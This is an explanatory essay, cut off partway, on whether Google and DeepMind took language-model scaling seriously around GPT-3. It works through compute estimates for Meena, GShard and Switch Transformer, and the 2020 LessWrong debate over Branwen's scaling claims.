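# Whether Google, DeepMind and other AI labs already took language-model scaling seriously in 2020–2021

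## The 2020 warning and how it can be tested

Scaling, in artificial intelligence, means improving a neural network by making it larger and training it on more data with more computation. In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a text-predicting network more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor. It could do a number of tasks that nobody had specifically trained it to do. That summer the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued, in an online comment and in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, that Google and its sister company DeepMind could easily afford to build a similar network but had not done so because they did not believe in scaling.

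Some readers worried that if the big laboratories really had underrated scaling, a persuasive piece of writing might change their minds. People concerned about AI risk did not want more labs racing each other. Whether the labs had underrated scaling depends on what they were building at the time and why. Much of that can be checked, since they eventually published papers on many of their large models.

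### Language models and the scaling laws

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and a model's size is usually given as the number of parameters. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is a penalty that grows as the probability assigned to the actual next token shrinks. An algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and the process repeats over billions of tokens. The trained model can also generate text by repeatedly picking a likely next token and adding it to the text.

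In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as parameters, data or training compute grew, so long as none of these held the others back. (Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model.) The curve is a power law. For the GPT-3 family of models OpenAI's fit was

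L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where L is the loss and C is the compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is what a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second gets through in a day, about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The exponent is tiny, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about a tenth. The curve was attractive because it kept its shape over many orders of magnitude, so a lab could estimate a model's loss before training it, though not what the model would be able to do. Branwen calculated that a thousand times GPT-3's compute would lower the loss from about 1.73 to about 1.24. He said he didn't know what abilities would come with that drop, and knew of nobody who did.

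OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper, by Tom Brown and colleagues, on 28 May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2 had in 2019, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web. Its design was simple and already established, but few-shot prompting worked surprisingly well. In few-shot prompting, a user puts a few worked examples of a task, such as translation, arithmetic or unscrambling anagrams, into the input, and the model continues the pattern without further training.

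Even Branwen had not predicted this. He had expected something nearer 100 billion parameters, and the results of earlier large models from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Salesforce had made him suspect that the gains were already shrinking. The labs were looking at the same results, so it was not foolish to doubt in early 2020 that a 175-billion-parameter model would be worth the money.

### Counting compute

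Parameter counts are a poor guide to what a lab spent. Compute is better, and a simple formula gives a good estimate of it:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses on each token, and D is the number of tokens in training. The 6 comes from how training works. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Passing the error backwards, to find out which way to nudge each parameter, costs about twice as much again. For GPT-3:

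6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

*The Scaling Hypothesis* gives GPT-3's compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which converts to 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, so the shortcut is off by less than one percent.

The formula covers only the run that produced the finished model, and leaves out small-scale tests, abandoned runs and salaries. Abandoned full-size runs may have added little to the total for GPT-3. OpenAI seems to have trained the 175-billion-parameter version once, and it declined to retrain it because of the cost, even after finding that some test questions had leaked into the training data.

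A dense model, such as GPT-3, uses all its parameters on every token. A sparse or mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so N in the formula counts only the active parameters, which can be far fewer than the advertised total.

A hypothetical sparse model with a trillion parameters, ten billion of them active, would take 1.8 × 10²² FLOP to train on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. That is about 6 percent of the compute used to train GPT-3, although the model has nearly six times as many parameters. Parameter count can also overstate the compute used to train a dense model. A dense model with as many parameters as GPT-3, trained on a tenth as many tokens, needs a tenth of the compute.

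In 2017, DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. OpenAI estimated that its training took 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is roughly half the compute used to train GPT-3 three years later. Nobody in the argument that followed seriously claimed that Google or DeepMind lacked the hardware.

### Jones's prediction

The argument began under *Are we in an AI overhang?* (July 2020), a post by Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is much discussed, and by 28 July readers of the technology news site Slashdot (2020) were arguing about it. Jones used "overhang" to mean a period when people could already build a far more capable AI system but haven't, because nobody has realised it's possible. He feared the world was in one. He wrote that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger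 at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months".

He argued mostly from budgets. He estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million in compute and perhaps another $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and about the same on capital equipment, so he reasoned that they could afford a billion dollars for a GPT a hundred times larger. Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google, was raising $2 billion at a time for a product much further from market. In his view, the companies had the money but lacked executives who saw language processing as a business.

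Jones also considered what might limit scaling. He did not think data would, because a model a thousand times larger would need about 10 trillion tokens, and the world's books alone contain more words than that. He saw chips as a more serious constraint. GPT-3 had taken about 500 GPU-years, equal to one percent of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so several companies scaling up a hundredfold at once could exhaust the supply. He was also unsure whether anyone could network 500,000 GPUs, since networking 500 was already hard.

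In the scaling-law paper itself, Kaplan and colleagues expected their trend to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of training compute, less than three times what GPT-3 used. One commenter took this to mean that GPT-3 was already close to the limit. Another replied that the estimate was very vague, that the breakdown could come anywhere between 10,000 and 1,000,000 petaflop/s-days, and that GPT-3 was still exactly on the trend line. A cautious lab could have taken the paper's prediction as a respectable reason to wait.

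The 100x forecast uses two vague terms. "Larger" might mean parameters, compute or money. If it means compute, the target is 3.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. "Months" has no obvious upper limit, though Jones later set it at 18 while backing away from the prediction.

### What Branwen claimed, and when

One of the first commenters on the post fairly objected that Google and DeepMind might already have trained such models in private. Google had invented the transformer, the architecture GPT-3 uses, and neither company was stupid. A company that thought it was close to general intelligence would also have good reasons to keep quiet.

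Branwen replied in the thread that, as far as he could tell, they had no such thing, because they did not believe in scaling the way Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI did. He had in mind the strong form of the scaling hypothesis, which is that making simple neural networks much larger, with more data and compute, is enough to produce general intelligence.

He said the two labs doubted scaling for different reasons. He called Google Brain, Google's in-house deep learning group, "entirely too practical and short-term focused" for expensive speculation. He thought it might experiment with a sparse model, but mostly in the hope of using it in Google Translate.

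DeepMind, especially its co-founder Demis Hassabis, expected to reach general intelligence by working out what each module of the brain does and building the modules one at a time. Branwen granted that DeepMind would use large amounts of compute once someone found a design that scaled, as it had for Go and the video game StarCraft. Otherwise, in his view, it was in no hurry, because it had Google's money and had already secured a great deal of talent.

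OpenAI had fewer staff and less funding than DeepMind, so it was making a start-up's bet on what it believed was an important secret. Branwen thought rivals could copy the work fairly easily, on budgets that were trivial compared with their other spending, but lacked "the courage of their convictions".

Branwen's newsletter *July 2020 News* (2020) records that he considerably expanded his essay on GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis that month. The essay contains most of the LessWrong comment almost word for word. He kept editing it, so a sentence in the current version may date from 2020 or from years later, but the passages that matter here can be dated from internal clues.

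| Passage | Date |
|---|---|
| Google Brain and DeepMind do not believe in scaling; rivals lack conviction | Late July 2020, in the LessWrong comment |
| GPT-3 is unlikely to start an arms race | Summer 2020 at the earliest, since it mentions public access to GPT-3 |
| DeepMind holds a "weak scaling hypothesis" | No internal date; the phrase is not in the July comment |
| A challenge to name one dense model as large as Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG, GPT-3 aside | About the end of August 2020, "a quarter year on" from GPT-3 |
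| No other model has even exceeded 17 billion parameters | 26 October 2020 |
| A bracketed "Roughly, yes" after the question whether GPT-3 would start an arms race | 19 October 2025 |

Branwen's evidence about what people inside the labs believed was fairly thin. He was an outsider, and he relied on the tone of machine learning researchers on Twitter and the kind of work the labs published. The missing models are a better argument, because anyone could refute it by naming one, but the argument only holds for dense models. When a commenter in the LessWrong thread asked how big Google's translation network was, someone replied that the best such system had recently reached 600 billion parameters, more than three times as many as GPT-3. That system was a sparse mixture-of-experts model. In a note to the essay, Branwen compared such models to a few hundred shallow models glued together and judged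 that they probably would not learn the same interesting things as a dense model of the same nominal size.

Even if no dense rival existed, lack of conviction was only one possible reason, and commenters suggested others. Google might have had no product in which GPT-3 would be profitable, although somebody objected that better text representations for search and advertising ought to be worth billions. It might have been looking for a better architecture first, or it might already have been working towards a larger model. One reader pointed out that in 2019 Google Brain had needed only half a year to build T5, a transformer eight times the size of GPT-2, and had concluded that size was a key component of progress. The reader thought it might well release a model with a trillion parameters before the year was out.

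### The warning

Another reader thanked Branwen for the comment and planned to pass it on to a Reddit forum and to Hacker News. Someone replied that they doubted it was good for the comment to get a lot of attention. This person said that OpenAI was more altruistic than the typical AI group and that the comment was "a persuasive essay for why other groups should compete with them".

The first answer to this was that tech executives hardly needed the help. They could easily wonder for themselves why a competitor had a transformative capability and they didn't, and leaders within both Google Brain and DeepMind were probably already arguing about it. If anything was going to alert them, it was OpenAI's own decision to let outsiders use GPT-3, which let everyone see the evidence.

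A further reply distinguished having an idea from turning an organisation around, which is much harder. I think the thread needed more of that distinction. Carmakers could have decided at any time in the previous fifteen years that the future was electric, but most had been very slow to switch.

The site's curator raised the same concern when promoting Jones's post to a wider readership. The post might be an information hazard, meaning true information that does harm by spreading, because companies could read that they had an overhang and scale up without concern for safety. After talking to others, the curator decided that the added risk was small, because the view was already reasonably common among machine learning people, many people had already read the post on Hacker News, and it discussed safety more than whatever would replace it probably would. The curator also thought that open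 discussion might help people coordinate.

Branwen himself wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that few organisations were likely to change their research philosophy because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race. This prediction fits his diagnosis better than the warning does, because people too set in their ways to be moved by GPT-3 would not be moved by a comment about it.

The warning assumes that the labs were unconvinced about scaling but that an essay could convince them. An essay would have told them nothing new if they were already convinced, and it would not have persuaded them if they were as stubborn as Branwen thought. It also had to add something to what GPT-3 had already revealed. Branwen quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was that it could be built. By that reasoning, OpenAI revealed the secret with GPT-3 on 28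 May, two months before anyone on LessWrong wrote about Google's attitude to scaling.

### Spending and believing

People in this debate often treat two claims as one, though one could be true without the other. The first is that the labs spent heavily on large language models, and the second is that they believed the scaling hypothesis and bet on it.

A lab can spend heavily on compute without believing in scaling. Google could train an enormous translation model because better translation is worth money, without having any view about general intelligence. DeepMind's Go program used half as much compute as GPT-3, under a philosophy that Branwen considered the opposite of OpenAI's. A lab that does believe in scaling may also not spend on it for a while, if its researchers cannot get the budget.

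Branwen's claim was about what the labs believed, but he supported it largely with facts about which models existed. In the July comment he proposed to watch whether organisations beyond "the usual suspects" would take part in scaling or go on dismissing it. His list of usual suspects included Google Brain, DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and Facebook, which were already training large models, yet he had just described two of them as unbelievers. These descriptions are consistent if participating means spending and dismissing means not believing, but a reader could easily miss the shift from belief to spending.

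Spending is arguably what matters to people worried about a race. A company that builds ever larger models to sell advertising adds as much to the competition as one that builds them because it believes in scaling. Belief matters when asking whether an essay could still have changed anything.

Nobody outside can inspect a lab's beliefs. Its projects leave better traces, and Branwen himself advised paying more attention to what people do than to what they say. Five questions about each system get at most of what can be known:

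1. When did the project begin? Work under way before 28 May 2020 cannot be a reaction to GPT-3, still less to a comment written in July. The date of the paper is a bad substitute, because labs can publish many months after training ends.
2. How much compute did the training run take, as a fraction of GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP? Something close to 1 or above means that the lab was spending at OpenAI's level. A few hundredths means that it wasn't, whatever the press release gave as the parameter count.
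3. Was the model dense or sparse, and on how many tokens did the lab train it? Without these the compute figure can't be worked out, and Branwen's challenge was about dense models only.
4. What did the lab say the model was for? A system meant for translation or for showing off new hardware is weaker evidence of belief than one that a lab built to find out what size alone would bring. Stated purposes are partly public relations, so this answer deserves less trust than the compute figure.
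5. What did the lab do next? A single large model might be an experiment or a matter of prestige. A larger successor, on a bigger budget, looks more like a bet.

The last answer is of little use without the first, because a large model alone doesn't show when a lab began to believe in scaling. A lab that trained a modest model in 2019 and a huge one in 2021 may have believed in scaling all along, or it may have changed its mind because of GPT-3.

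## Google's Meena chatbot, January 2020

Google trained a chatbot called Meena in December 2019, five months before OpenAI announced GPT-3. Training Meena took about a third as much compute as training GPT-3, although Meena has only 2.6 billion parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) presented Meena in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* on 28 January, the same month OpenAI published its scaling laws. They all worked at Google Brain, which Branwen would later call too practical for expensive speculation.

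### How Google built it

Meena is a transformer with an encoder that reads up to seven turns of the conversation so far and a decoder that writes the reply one token at a time. Google used a variant called the Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had found by testing many designs on a smaller task. The best version of Meena has one encoder block and thirteen decoder blocks, and the encoder and decoder each handle at most 128 tokens.

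Meena was trained on public social media conversations. The team treated each message as a reply to the messages above it, and removed any that contained a web address, came from an account with "bot" in its name, appeared more than 100 times or were flagged as offensive by a commercial filter. That left 867 million pairs of context and reply, containing about 40 billion words. This was 341 gigabytes of text, more than eight times as much as OpenAI had used for GPT-2.

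Meena was trained to predict the next token, as GPT-3 was. Training ran for 30 days on a pod of 1,024 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks. Each TPU had two cores with 16 gigabytes of memory apiece, and this memory seems to have limited Meena's size. The team made the model so large that each core had room for only eight training examples alongside the parameters. A larger model would have had to be split across cores.

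### Scoring a conversation

To evaluate Meena, the team had crowd workers judge whether each reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. For example, "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis" but would fit dozens of other conversations, while a reply about Roger Federer is specific. The final score, the sensibleness and specificity average, is the mean of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

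The second question is meant to identify evasive bots. The team built a bot that replied "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to everything else. The workers judged 70 percent of its replies sensible, compared with 62 percent for Microsoft's neural chatbot DialoGPT, which was plainly better at conversation. With specificity included, the evasive bot's score fell to 35 percent, while DialoGPT scored 51 percent.

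Those figures come from a fixed set of 1,477 short contexts. In a second test people chatted freely with each system for 14 to 28 turns, over at least 100 conversations, and workers labelled the replies in the same way:

| Speaker | Score in free conversation | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | Google volunteers chatting with each other |
| Meena, full version | 79% | The network plus tuned reply selection and filters |
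| Meena, base version | 72% | The network with simple reply selection |
| Cleverbot | 56% | An older public chatbot |
| Mitsuku | 56% | A five-time winner of the Loebner Prize for chatbots |
| DialoGPT | 48% | A neural network with 762 million parameters |
| XiaoIce | 31% | A Mandarin-language chatbot |

Google ran this comparison itself, and the rival chatbots were at some disadvantage. DialoGPT's developers had not released the code that selects its replies, so Google wrote its own. XiaoIce's developers design it for long-term engagement with users and told Google's team that a reduced version had been online during the tests.

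The scores of 79 for Meena and 86 for people also understate how far Meena was from human conversation. People made sense 97 percent of the time and lost most of their points on specificity, where they scored 75. The fixed contexts were mostly small talk, with no arithmetic or hard factual questions. Meena could still be funny. In one conversation, which the team acknowledged selecting, it claimed that cows go to Harvard and horses go to "Hayvard", a joke the team could not find in the training data.

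### Better prediction, better conversation

The result that matters most for the argument about scaling concerns perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It is the loss in another form:

perplexity = e^L

where L is the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Lower is better, and the minimum is 1. Meena reached 10.2, and an ordinary transformer trained for the same number of steps reached 10.7.

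Adiwardana and colleagues trained many versions of Meena, varying the number of layers, the length of training and the architecture, and plotted each version's score from human raters against its perplexity. The relationship was close to linear, with perplexity accounting for 93 percent of the variation in score in free conversation and 94 percent on the fixed contexts. This surprised the team, because earlier research had found that automatic measures agreed poorly with human judgements of dialogue.

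The scaling laws had not shown what a lower loss would let a model do. Meena's results answered that question for one ability, conversation. If more compute lowers the loss, and a lower loss improves conversation, then more compute improves it too. The team did not quite say this, but it wrote that a human-level score might be within reach if perplexity kept improving.

"Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot" addressed whether a chatbot needed extra hand-made components or whether one could "simply take an end-to-end model and make it bigger". Google's researchers believed Meena had settled the question in favour of making the model bigger.

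Meena gave only limited evidence for scaling. Every version on the trend line was trained on the same conversations, and the team said it did not know whether the trend would continue at lower perplexities. The last seven percentage points of Meena's score came from changes unrelated to size. Two came from changing how it picks among likely tokens, and five from a rule against repetition, which the team added because about a third of the base version's conversations had become repetitive.

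### A third of GPT-3's compute

The usual way to estimate Meena's compute begins with the number of tokens it processed. Each of the 2,048 cores held eight examples of up to 256 tokens, which makes about 4.2 million tokens per training step. A step took about a second. Over 30 days that adds up to roughly 10 trillion tokens, the figure that Adiwardana and colleagues reported. The dataset had only 61 billion tokens, so the model went through it 164 times. Repeated passes cost as much as fresh text, so they all count:

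6 × (2.6 × 10⁹) × (10¹³) = 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP

That is half of GPT-3's total. A later measurement was lower. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) found that each of the 1,024 chips had averaged 42.3 trillion operations a second, which over 30 days gives 1.12 × 10²³ FLOP, or 36 percent of GPT-3's total. Two of Meena's makers, Quoc Le and David So, worked on the measurement.

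Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, uses Google's measured figure in its table *Compute-intensive models*. It also lists the token-based estimate of 1.56 × 10²³ and a hardware estimate of 9.8 × 10²². The hardware estimate is lower than Google's figure because it assumes the chips ran at 30 percent of their top speed, when they actually ran at 34 percent.

The reasons the token-based estimate is too high are less obvious. The step time of "about a second" is rounded, and steps of 1.4 seconds would close the gap. The estimate also counts every parameter on every token, but in Meena the context goes through the encoder and the reply through the decoder. If both were full, each parameter processed only 5 trillion tokens, which lowers the total to 7.8 × 10²² FLOP. The measured figure lies between the two estimates.

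The Meena paper compares architectures after 738,000 steps, which doesn't fit the other figures. At one second per step, that would take eight and a half days, not 30. If the final model also stopped at that point, it saw about 3 trillion tokens, and even the generous version of the formula gives less than half the compute that Google measured. Google's measurement doesn't depend on the number of steps or tokens, so a third of GPT-3's compute is a safer estimate than a half.

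Meena's parameter count doesn't show how much compute Google used to train it. Meena has 67 times fewer parameters than GPT-3, but by Google's count it processed 33 times as many tokens. It was too small to meet Branwen's challenge to name a dense model as large as Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter one. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) presents Epoch's list of training runs above 10²³ FLOP. The first two entries are Go programs that DeepMind published in 2017, and Meena comes next, ahead of GPT-3. Among the runs Epoch knows of, Meena's was therefore the largest for a language model in the months before GPT-3.

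Google used this compute to train Meena on the same conversations many times, which risked overfitting, where a network keeps improving on its training text while getting worse on new text. The team saw this happen and countered it by randomly switching off a tenth of the signals in parts of the network during training. OpenAI later used its larger compute budget mostly to train a bigger network, and showed it much less text. Meena is good evidence that Google would pay for a long training run, but weaker evidence that it wanted the largest possible model.

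### Google's earlier large models

Some people at Google had wanted very large models for years. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini et al., 2017) trained sparse language models with up to 137 billion parameters on 100 billion words of news. Prediction improved up to 68 billion parameters and got worse at 137 billion, possibly because the network had become too sparse. Each word used only about 8 million parameters, not counting the layers that turn words into numbers and back. By the 6ND formula, training took about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than 1/60,000 of GPT-3's compute. But the team already aimed to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words, and thought that more hardware would be enough to get there. The team included Jeff Dean, who was Google's head of research by the time of GPT-3.

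In September 2019 Google trained the largest version of T5, a dense model with 11 billion parameters meant to handle many language tasks in a single format. Patterson and colleagues put its compute at 4.05 × 10²² FLOP, 13 percent of GPT-3's. They noted that Google had trained it until its accuracy was good enough, not until it stopped improving. According to the LessWrong reader, T5's makers had concluded that size was a key component of progress. Three months later Google trained Meena with nearly three times the compute and a quarter of the parameters. T5's 11 billion parameters would not have fitted in one core's memory, so Google could already split a dense model across cores.

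### The memo and the refusal

Meena began around 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, a YouTube engineer who is listed as Daniel Adiwardana, the paper's first author. The fullest account is a 2023 Wall Street Journal report, also published by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Noam Shazeer, who had led the 2017 work on sparse models and helped to invent the transformer, later recalled that De Freitas had recruited "an army of 20% helpers" (Business Insider, 2023). Google let staff spend a fifth of their time on their own projects, and according to Shazeer these helpers were neglecting their day jobs.

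Shazeer became Meena's best-known advocate. He wrote a memo predicting that it could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars. Outsiders know about the memo from people familiar with it who spoke to the Journal, whose account also appears in International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*. According to that article, Shazeer helped De Freitas build Meena, but according to the earlier report, he joined the project after the paper came out. The paper fits the earlier report better, since it thanks Shazeer without listing him as an author. It also thanks Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI for comments on a draft, so at least one of the people Branwen credited with believing in scaling knew about Meena before its release.

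The team wanted to let outsiders use the chatbot, at least in a limited way, as OpenAI had first released GPT-2, but Google's leadership refused. Gaurav Nemade, then the project's product manager, said they refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. In Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, he put more weight on public relations and the memory of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into praising Hitler in 2016. Both accounts come from Nemade, so they don't corroborate each other much.

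Shazeer gave a similar explanation, though. He thought large companies worried about launching something that "can say anything" and weighed the risk against what they stood to gain. A Google spokesman said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product safe for daily use. Shazeer and De Freitas then worked on LaMDA, Meena's successor, and left Google in 2021 to found their own chatbot company.

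### Whether Google believed in it

Google's spending on Meena is weaker evidence of the company's beliefs than the amount suggests. Patterson and colleagues calculated that training Meena used 0.0019 percent of the energy Google consumed in 2019. Google gave the project, which had started as one engineer's hobby, a thousand of its chips for a month. A run a third the size of GPT-3's needed some support from research managers, but a company that rich could approve it without a chief executive who expected scaling to produce general intelligence.

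Evidence that staff believed in scaling is easier to find. The Meena team wrote that a bigger network could do the work of hand-built components, and Shazeer's group was aiming for a trillion parameters in 2017. Branwen's description of Google Brain as practical and short-term doesn't fit these people. But none of them claimed in these papers that scale alone would produce general intelligence, and the memo was a forecast about a product.

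Google's refusal to release Meena is also ambiguous. Executives would have refused if they thought chatbots were toys, or if they thought chatbots were powerful and feared what they might say under Google's name. The work they funded next is better evidence of what they believed.

By July 2020 Google's researchers had been saying in print for six months that a bigger model makes a better chatbot, so they had little to learn from Branwen's comment. The executives' stated reason for their refusal was that a chatbot might embarrass the company or harm its users, and an essay about scaling laws would not have addressed that concern.

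## Google's sparse models, GShard and Switch Transformer

When OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, Google was already working on a translation model with more than three times as many parameters. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) presented this 600-billion-parameter model in June. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) presented a language model with 1.6 trillion parameters, nine times as many as GPT-3, in January 2021. Noam Shazeer, who had led Google's 2017 work on sparse models, worked on both.

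GShard and Switch Transformer are mixtures of experts, so their parameter counts overstate the compute used to train them. Branwen knew about GShard but discounted it because he thought that idle parameters do little and that Google mainly wanted a translation tool. The two papers report enough measurements to check much of this.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A transformer is a stack of layers, and a typical layer has two parts. Attention lets each token draw on information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many, called experts, each with its own parameters. A small network called the router picks which experts process each token.

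By the time a token reaches the router, it is a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. The router multiplies them by a matrix of trainable weights, which gives one score, h, for each expert. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(h_i) / Σ_j e^(h_j)

If the router gives three experts scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Switch Transformer sends the token only to the expert with the highest probability and multiplies that expert's output by 0.67. This multiplication makes it possible to train the router. Training works by small adjustments, which can't directly improve an all-or-nothing choice of expert, but they can raise or lower the 0.67 depending on whether the expert's output helped.

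GShard sends each token to up to two experts and adds their outputs, weighted by their probabilities. When the second expert's probability is low, GShard often skips it to leave room for other tokens.

Room is limited because TPUs need to know the size of every array before a program starts. Each expert therefore has a fixed number of places for tokens:

capacity = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

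A batch is the group of tokens that the model processes in one training step. With a batch of 1,000 tokens, 10 experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has room for 125 tokens. If the router picks the same expert for 140 tokens, the last 15 skip the layer and continue to the next one unchanged. A larger capacity factor means fewer tokens skip the layer, but more computation is wasted on empty slots. In Switch Transformer, typically fewer than 1 percent of tokens skipped the layer.

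Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few favourite experts. These then get most of the training, while the others learn hardly anything. Both teams added a penalty for uneven routing to the loss. In Switch Transformer the penalty is

α × N × Σ_i (f_i × P_i)

where N is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens that the router sends to expert i, P_i is the average probability it gives that expert, and α is 0.01. With four experts and an even split, every f and every P is ¼, so the penalty equals α. If the router sends every token to one expert with near certainty, the penalty is almost 4α. Training reduces it by moving probability away from crowded experts.

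A small example shows why this design appeals to anyone who wants a large model cheaply. Suppose a token is a list of 1,000 numbers, and a feed-forward network expands it to 4,000 numbers and shrinks it back to 1,000. That takes 2 × 1,000 × 4,000 = 8 million parameters, and the attention part has about 4 million more. If experts of the same size replace the feed-forward network and each token uses one of them, the totals are:

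| Layer | Total parameters | Parameters used on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 12 million | 12 million |
| 100 experts | 804 million | 12.1 million |
| 1,000 experts | 8,005 million | 13 million |

Using a hundred experts multiplies the number of parameters by 67 but adds less than 1 percent to the arithmetic per token. The extra arithmetic comes from the router, which needs 1,000 weights for each expert.

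The idle parameters still take up memory, so Google placed different experts on different TPU cores. At each expert layer, a core sends its tokens to the cores that hold the chosen experts, and these send the results back. This communication took 16 percent of the time spent in those layers when Lepikhin and colleagues used 128 experts per layer, and 36 percent when they used 2,048.

### GShard's 600 billion parameters

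Strictly speaking, GShard is the software that Google used to divide the model among its chips. A programmer writes the model as if for one enormous computer and marks how to split a few of the large arrays, and a compiler works out the rest. The translation model was an ambitious demonstration of the software.

The GShard model translates from 100 languages into English. Its largest version has 36 layers, and every second layer has 2,048 experts. Google trained it for four days on 1,024 TPUs with two cores each, placing one expert from each of these layers on every core. Meena used the same number of TPUs for 30 days. The training data was about 13 billion examples of translated text collected from the web.

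To measure quality, the team used BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one. Google's separate models for individual languages averaged 30.8. The team trained six sparse models on a trillion tokens each, and also a dense model on the same data:

| Model | Layers | Parameters | Chip time in core-years | Average BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 experts per layer | 12 | 12.5 billion | 1.9 | 36.7 |
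| 512 experts per layer | 12 | 50 billion | 4.9 | 40.0 |
| 2,048 experts per layer | 12 | 200 billion | 7.5 | 41.3 |
| 128 experts per layer | 36 | 37 billion | 6.1 | 39.0 |
| 512 experts per layer | 36 | 150 billion | 15.5 | 43.7 |
| 2,048 experts per layer | 36 | 600 billion | 22.4 | 44.3 |
| Dense | 96 | 2.3 billion | 235.5 | 36.9 |

The largest model scores highest, but parameter count doesn't fully explain the results. The 150-billion-parameter model, with 36 layers, beats the 200-billion-parameter model, with only 12, by 2.4 points. Going from 150 billion to 600 billion parameters adds just 0.6 points. Lepikhin and colleagues noticed the diminishing returns from extra experts, and warned in their conclusion that "mere parameter counting" can mislead.

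GShard also describes an attempt at a 60-layer model with a trillion parameters. Google's researchers could train it with careful manual attention, but they ran into numerical problems and left out the results because others might not be able to reproduce them.

Training the dense model took more than six weeks, but OpenAI had posted the GPT-3 paper less than five weeks before GShard appeared at the end of June. Google must have started these experiments before GPT-3 was public, so the GPT-3 paper can't have prompted them. Lepikhin and colleagues had read it by the time they finished writing, since they mention GPT-3 among related work.

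GShard took far less compute to train than GPT-3. Patterson and colleagues reported that training the 600-billion-parameter GShard model used 24 megawatt-hours of electricity, compared with 232 for Meena. If the chips did about as much arithmetic per unit of energy in both runs, GShard needed 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, or 4 percent of GPT-3's total. An estimate from chip time gives about 5 percent, since GShard used 22.4 core-years and Meena used 168.

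Training the dense model took 235.5 core-years, more than Google used for Meena, even though the dense model served only as a comparison. But this figure overstates the efficiency of sparse models. By the 6ND formula, training 2.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, hardly more than the sparse model needed. Most of the tenfold difference in chip time therefore probably comes from the dense model's poor use of the hardware. Lepikhin and colleagues noted that chips are idle much of the time when a dense model's layers are spread over many of them.

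### Switch Transformer and the trillion mark

Switch Transformer applied the same idea beyond translation. Fedus and colleagues started from T5, Google's 2019 dense language model, and trained their models to fill in the 15 percent of tokens that had been removed from English web text. They aimed to maximise the number of parameters simply and efficiently.

Fedus and colleagues presented their work as an extension of OpenAI's scaling laws, which had covered parameters, data and compute. In a dense model, more parameters always mean more computation on each token. They proposed a fourth way to scale, adding parameters while keeping the computation per example fixed.

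Switch Transformer's main technical change was to use one expert per token instead of two. Shazeer's 2017 team had guessed that a router needed to compare at least two experts to learn. Fedus and colleagues found that one was enough. With 128 experts per layer, the fastest one-expert model reached a set level of quality in 63 hours, and the fastest two-expert model took 69. A dense T5 with 739 million parameters took 131 hours on the same hardware.

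Adding experts also made a small model learn much faster. A version of the 223-million-parameter T5-Base with 64 experts per layer needed 60,000 training steps to predict text as well as the original did after 450,000. But the returns diminished here too. Doubling that model from 7.4 to 14.7 billion parameters lowered the loss by only 0.005.

The larger models compare with T5 as follows. Operations per sequence are the arithmetic in one forward pass through the model, without the backward pass that training adds:

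| Model | Type | Parameters | Operations per sequence | Loss after 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | Dense | 0.2 billion | 0.124 trillion | 1.556 |
| Switch-Base | Sparse | 7 billion | 0.124 trillion | 1.306 |
| T5-Large | Dense | 0.7 billion | 0.425 trillion | 1.350 |
| T5-XXL | Dense | 11 billion | 6.3 trillion | 1.095 |
| Switch-XXL | Sparse | 395 billion | 6.3 trillion | 1.008 |
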